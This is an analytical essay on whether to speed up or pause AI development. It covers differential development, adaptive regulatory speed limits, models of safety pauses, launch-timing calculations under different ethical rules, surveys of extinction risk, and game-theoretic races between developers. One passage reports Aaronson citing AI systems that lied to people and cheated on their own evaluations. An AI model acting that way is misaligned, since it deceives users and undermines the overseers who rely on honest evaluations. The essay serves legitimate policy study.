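The case for speed applies when everything that affects risk speeds up, including safety measures. *AI acceleration* in Faster, please! overlooks this when it cites the 2024 paper and concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. A company can speed up AI without speeding up the laws and treaties needed to control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* warns that if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, people will have far less time to handle the resulting problems.

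Differential development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Bostrom recommended it in his 2002 essay. Suppose that engineered pathogens will become widely available in 10 years and fast vaccines against them in 30, and that each year in between carries a 0.5% risk of extinction:

- If nothing changes, the gap lasts 20 years and the total risk is about 10%.
- If both technologies arrive ten years earlier, the gap and the risk stay the same.
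- If only the vaccines arrive ten years earlier, the gap shrinks to 10 years and the risk to 5%.
- If only the pathogens arrive ten years earlier, the gap grows to 30 years and the risk to 14%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. Without such policies, economies may favor the wrong technologies. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh suggested that modern economies may be systematically better at producing dangerous capabilities than at producing the safeguards to control them.

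Buterin's d/acc is a program for differential development. He wants faster progress on defenses such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information, without making people's safety depend on one powerful government or company. He doesn't rule out slowing AI, and in early 2025 he suggested creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if it needed time to prepare.

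This approach works best against dangers that many people could unleash, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. Defenses designed by humans might not hold against a hostile superintelligence.

Faster growth could also make unsafe AGI more likely to arrive before safe AGI. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, the commenter riceissa cites two arguments for this. The computer scientist Wei Dai argues that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and receives less effort. Yudkowsky argues that unsafe AGI benefits more from extra computing power, and that the work of building it is easier to divide among many people.

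Another commenter, Alex HT, replies that safety depends on the resources people spend on it, and that extra time won't help a poor and reckless society. But he concedes that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits the model attributes to growth may never appear.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Governments may have to decide how fast AI should advance before they know how dangerous it is. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways to find out. People can scale the technology up and see what happens (learning by doing), or they can wait, since some side effects take time to appear. Waiting postpones the benefits, but learning by doing is risky under their assumption that nobody can scale the technology back down.

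Koh and Sanguanmoo model one regulator and one company. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it captures a large share of the gains or bears a small share of the harm. They show that the regulator's best policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale the technology by each date and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

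An example shows why a cap is enough. Suppose a larger AI system would bring society a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it isn't. Society should want it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. A company that gets the same gain but bears only a third of the loss will want it whenever the chance is below 50%. If the company stops, it must think the chance of harm is at least 50%, so society should want it to stop too. The regulator therefore has to keep the company from going too fast, but never has to push it to go faster.

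The speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows and however biased it is. The regulator still weighs the chance that AI is safe against the chance that it isn't, so this differs from maximin. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. Both results still hold if waiting gives people time to make a dangerous technology safe.

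Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how fast AI should advance, and they think in hindsight that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature. Their model has only one company, so it leaves out the danger that a rival outside the regulator's reach will ignore the limit.

### What a year's pause could achieve

The value of waiting depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator can promise without knowing this. In the model, an AI lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. The dangerous period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually everything.

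Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk that humans permanently lose control of AI. These estimates are judgments, and the 75% figure is far above the 5–10% medians Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers.

The regulator wants to keep the risk below about 5% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, since a rival would need about that long to catch up. With no safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times too dangerous, so its risk would have to be halved 5.8 times. Even if the lab put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months on Gan's central assumption, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as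 productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both goals.

Under Gan's proposed policy, learn-then-replay, the lab does only safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It spends the rest on safety. If safety research is 69% as productive as assumed, the lab keeps both promises and the total risk is 8%. If the assumption is exactly right, the risk is 2%. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, equivalent to losing 13% of the value of five years of service.

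The best time to pause depends on how well early lessons carry over to later systems. A short pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained per month, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the monthly danger of keeping the current AI running. In Gan's scenario, an early pause works best because the first AI is fairly safe and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. If the lab shifts its computing power from capability research to safety research for a year at the start, the total risk falls from 75% to 15%.

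If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies, the best time to start shifts to about nine months in. The risk then falls only to 27%. Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and pause afterward relies on a similar rise in the productivity of safety research.

If safety research achieves nothing, slower development can increase the danger, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. In one of Gan's examples, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power extends the 18 months to 30 and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with dangerous systems.

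But a year's pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even then. The lab would wait while its AI was still relatively safe, then use the accumulated computing power to get through the most dangerous stages faster. The pause could instead raise the total risk if rushing made each advance riskier.

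## Both rules applied to one AI deployment decision

Suppose one government controls the only AI system that could become superintelligent, and must decide when to launch it. Launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. Safety research steadily reduces the risk, so a launch after t years carries a risk of:

p(t) = 0.2 × e^(−0.1t)

That is 12% after five years, 7% after ten and 3% after twenty. The other inputs are also invented:

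- Each year before the launch, there is a 0.1% chance that something else destroys civilization. A successful launch ends that danger.
- A successful launch raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year.
- It also raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, as in Bostrom's 2026 model.

At first, safety research increases the chance of a safe launch at a rate of 2.5% a year (0.1 × 0.2/0.8). Whether that justifies waiting depends on what people think a year of waiting loses:

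- A follower of maxipok counts only the 0.1% background risk.
- Someone who counts the life-years of people alive today puts the loss at about 2.4%, because people die while they wait.
- Someone who maximizes expected output puts it at about 7.6%, because output will be lower in every later year. This assumes that growth never levels off.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the risk falls. A follower of maxipok should wait 30 years, by which time the gain has dropped to 0.1% a year and the launch risk is 1%. Someone who counts life-years should wait three and a half months. Someone who maximizes output should launch today, and would do so at any risk up to 43%.

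| Rule | When to launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxipok | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| Maxipok with 1% background risk | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| Jones's welfare measure, γ = 2 | 24 years | 2% | 96% |
| Jones's welfare measure, log utility | 11 years | 7% | 92% |
| Life-years of people alive today | 3.5 months | 19% | 81% |
| Expected output | Now | 20% | 80% |

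The two rows based on Jones's welfare measure use an effective discount rate of 2%. In both, it is best to keep waiting after the risk has become acceptable. With γ = 2, a 4.9% risk is acceptable if the only alternative is never to launch, and the AI reaches that level after 14 years. Waiting another ten years is better, though, because safety is still improving quickly. With log utility, even today's 20% risk is acceptable on the same terms, but the best plan is to wait 11 years.

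Each choice does very badly by the standards that favor the others. Waiting 30 years makes output in every later year about 90% lower than launching today would. At the current death rate, 1.9 billion people would also die during the wait, more than the 1.3 billion expected lives that the safer launch would save among people alive today. But launching now lowers the chance of survival by 16 percentage points, which by Bostrom's exchange rate is as bad as a delay of 160 million years.

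### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one assumption in each row and leaves the rest alone:

| Change | Maxipok | Life-years | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 3.5 months | Now |
| Today's risk is 0.5% | Now | Now | Now |
| Today's risk is 60% | 41 years | 11 years | 3 years |
| Safety research achieves nothing | Now | Now | Now |
| Safety research removes 39% of the risk each year | 9 years | 3 years | 10 months |
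| Background risk is 2.5% a year | Now | Now | Now |
| People die at today's actual rate, 0.8% a year | 30 years | 11 years | Now |
| AI raises growth only to 3% | 30 years | 3.5 months | 7 years |
| Growth levels off and civilization lasts a million years | 30 years | 3.5 months | 30 years |

A follower of maxipok launches immediately if today's risk is below 1%, if background risk is at least 2.5% a year, or if safety research removes less than about 0.4% of the risk each year. Two followers might agree that today's risk is 20% but disagree about the last condition. One would wait for decades, while the other would launch today because they expect safety research to fail.

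The life-years result is so close to the borderline that small changes matter. Bostrom's table gives eight months for almost the same case, because he removes 10% of the risk each year while the formula here removes 9.5%. Adding the 0.1% background risk to ordinary deaths would eliminate the wait. The death rate matters much more, since replacing the model's 2.5% with the actual figure extends the wait to 11 years.

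The last row matters most to someone who maximizes output. It assumes that output can rise to 20,000 times today's level and then stays there. A year's delay then loses less than one of nearly a million years at that level. The background risk is over a thousand times larger than this loss, so an output maximizer chooses the same launch date as a follower of maxipok. Even if civilization lasts only 1,000 years, the output maximizer should still wait about 24 years.

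### Rules, values or probabilities

Émile Torres, a philosopher critical of both camps, argued in Truthdig that the camps' most significant difference is how they assess the existential risk from AGI. Verdon has called the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI "zero or near zero," while many people on the cautious side consider it substantial. Torres also quotes Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023 and described himself as a doomer who is "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI. Shear's position is consistent with the two camps wanting similar things and disagreeing about one danger.

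The calculations support Torres in one direction. If today's risk is 0.5%, launching now is the best choice under all three rules, so a follower of maxipok who came to share Verdon's estimate would have no reason to delay.

But if everyone agrees that the risk is 20%, their launch dates still differ by 30 years. Persuading someone who maximizes output that the risk is 20% instead of zero wouldn't change their decision, because they would accept a 43% risk. Torres could reply that leading accelerationists don't defend gambles that large. They usually argue that the danger is negligible, which would be unnecessary if they were willing to accept a 43% risk. That argument is good evidence of what they believe, though they may also make it because other people would reject the gamble.

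Part of the remaining gap comes from another forecast, whether growth will level off. People who disagree about this can reach opposite conclusions about AI even if they have the same values and estimate of extinction risk. In this example, changing that forecast alone moves the output maximizer's launch date from today to 30 years from now.

The difference between the impersonal and person-affecting views is harder to remove. With the actual death rate, someone who counts only people alive today launches after 11 years, while a follower of maxipok who accepts the same facts waits 30. Views about successors also affect the wait. A follower of maxipok who counts three-quarters of AI takeovers as successes, and so sees only a 5% risk of failure, would wait 16 years.

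Torres identifies the role of government as another disagreement. Most accelerationists are libertarians, and by Torres's account they think the best protection against one dangerous AGI is a thousand good ones. This is partly a claim about what makes AI safe. If safety comes from releasing many systems and letting them compete, holding one back achieves nothing, and a follower of maxipok should launch too. But this works only if the thousand systems are safe themselves and can stop the dangerous one before it does irreversible harm.

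### How much risk people expect

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one version of a question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four wordings, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

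The public's answers vary even more. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier polling in which Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. During a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so the rise mainly shows that the discussion influenced an already concerned audience.

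If we use these answers as today's risk in the example and leave everything else alone, the launch dates are:

| Estimate of the risk | Maxipok | Life-years | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (most common answer, US public) | 5 weeks | Now | Now |
| 5% (median AI researcher) | 16 years | Now | Now |
| 15% (median, US public) | 27 years | Now | Now |
| 50% (Harvard audience, before) | 39 years | 9 years | 17 months |
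| 70% (Harvard audience, after) | 43 years | 13 years | 5 years |

For followers of maxipok, the difference between a 1% and a 5% risk matters more than the difference between 5% and 15%. The choice of average also matters, because a government that gave every researcher's estimate equal weight would use the mean of 16.2% rather than the median of 5%, and would wait 28 years instead of 16.

These dates are only illustrations, because the surveys didn't ask about launching a particular system today. Most respondents probably assumed that developers would do some safety work first, so their estimates may be lower than the risk of an immediate launch. But the question for researchers covered all future AI and included disempowerment as well as extinction, which may have raised their estimates.

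It is also unclear how much weight the researchers' estimates deserve. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to study them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that attention to speculative disasters distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This criticism is about how much priority people give extinction, so it could be right even if 5% is a good estimate.

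### How much risk people would accept

How much danger someone expects is separate from how much they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a measure of the second, which he called the "Faust parameter". It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson said his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%. In the example, the launch risk falls to that level after 23 years.

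Some readers thought Aaronson was estimating the risk from AI. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that he hadn't been, but then gave the same figure, about 2%, as his probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and favored continuing AI research "with extreme caution."

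In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that he had reached the estimate by a rigorous method, taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his rationalist friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might. That mean is about 2%. He gave a much higher probability to a catastrophe in which AI was one of several causes.

Someone with a Faust parameter of 2% doesn't have to launch an AI when the risk is 2%. Aaronson was describing a single exchange of risk for knowledge, but a launch decision also involves deaths from disease, economic growth and the chance to make AI safer. Someone could accept more risk for a cure for aging than for a proof of a famous theorem. They could also be willing to accept a 2% risk but wait because another year would halve it.

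By 2025 Aaronson had come to think that governments should take a more cautious approach to AI, and that citizens should press them to do so. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he cited AI systems that had lied to people and cheated on their own evaluations, and companies that had dropped their safety commitments as they raced each other. He was still much less confident of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares were. He doubted, for example, that an AI could cover the Earth in self-replicating machines within days without running into practical obstacles.

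### When a rival can launch first

Now suppose the government has a rival that will launch a similar system in one year, with a 30% risk of killing everyone, and nobody can prevent the launch. A government following maxipok would like to wait 30 years but no longer can. Its best remaining option is to launch just before the rival, at a risk of 18%. If the rival reasons the same way, each has a motive to launch before the other, and both launch dates get earlier.

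*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this kind of race. Two players compete to deploy AGI, and only the first to deploy it gets the prize. If the AGI is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it.

Suppose the risk is 20%, deployment costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost each player 1,000. If the prize is worth V, the expected payoffs are:

- The player who deploys first gets 0.8V − 200 − 10.
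- The player who comes second gets −200.

The expected loss of 200 appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever V is more than 12.5. But the first player expects to gain overall only if V is more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region," where players race to deploy even though they expect a net loss. A planner who added up both players' payoffs would wait until V was more than 512.5.

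If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the planner's threshold would rise to about 5,000, but the racers would still deploy at 12.5. Tan concludes that a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not slow the race by itself. Such a disaster could also convince the racers that their systems are more likely to fail, which would raise their threshold because a failed launch wins no prize. But increasing the risk from 20% to 60% would only raise the threshold from 12.5 to 25.

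The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway at the same risk. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, the alternative would be worth 0 instead of −200, and the player would wait until V reached 262.5. Tan discusses a RAND model in which two players can agree to develop AGI safely if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the advantage of going first. He replies that the RAND model describes players who haven't started racing, while his own describes a race already under way. That difference is real, but countries and companies can sometimes change their plans during a race.

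Concern about safety can strengthen the incentive to deploy first. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has a 20% risk and its rival's a 30% risk. Coming second now has an expected payoff of −300. Deploying first is better even if the prize is worth nothing, because it replaces a more dangerous launch with a safer one. If each player thinks its own AGI is safer, those most worried about extinction have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

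Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make developers post a large deposit, which they lose if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To match the planner's threshold, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe launches. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the player who came second would have to receive about 49% of it. A winner who expected to dominate the world would have little reason to keep such a promise, so the agreement would have to remain enforceable after someone had won.

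### When stopping can persuade a rival to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion because its model allows a firm's decision to influence its rival. Two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and neither can restart. The further the leader advances, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, they keep earning profits from what they have built and face no further risk.

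A firm wants to continue as long as the proportional gain in its profits is larger than the risk of disaster. Part of that gain comes from taking business from its rival, which doesn't increase the two firms' combined profits. The firms therefore go further than they would if they decided jointly.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, if the firms agreed to stop at the same time, the point that was best for both would carry a total disaster risk of about 22%. When they compete, the risk is between 44% and 78%, even though each can see immediately when the other stops. It reaches 78% in the outcome that Fudenberg and Koh construct. These numbers illustrate the effect of competition and aren't estimates for AI.

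In this model, unlike Tan's, greater danger makes both firms stop earlier, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and stop too. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does, so the remaining problem is coordination.

Coordination becomes harder if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, continues. If the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both firms to race until a disaster happens, because neither expects to gain by stopping alone. With a shorter delay, they always stop eventually, though each still hopes the other will stop first.

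Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be facing an irrational rival that will never stop. In their example, racing on would bring disaster after one unit of time on average. Suppose that news of a stop takes two units to arrive:

- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, neither ever stops and disaster is certain.
- Between 9% and 17%, two rational firms might both stop immediately or might both race forever.
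- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems unlikely to do so. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low partly because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as continuing to race. Firms that gained more from racing would need more trust to stop.

Better monitoring doesn't always help. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news about the other arrives slowly, both might stop immediately. If it arrives somewhat faster, each would rather keep going until it had proof that the other had stopped, so neither would stop. Stopping first would be worthwhile only if news arrived much faster.

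The result also changes if the danger continues after the firms stop. A high but constant risk then gives them no reason to stop, because they face it either way. They stop only if going further would increase the risk enough. Firms that already expect a disaster may race longer, since they have less future profit to protect.

Fudenberg and Koh begin with two statements by AI executives at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that and thought it would be better for the world, but added that it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down.

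Both men were discussing a pause that nobody had yet offered them. Their answers fit Fudenberg and Koh's account of firms that would stop if their rivals did. But an executive who wanted to keep racing could safely give the same answer if he expected the others to refuse. A better test would be whether the companies would accept inspections that let their rivals confirm they had stopped.
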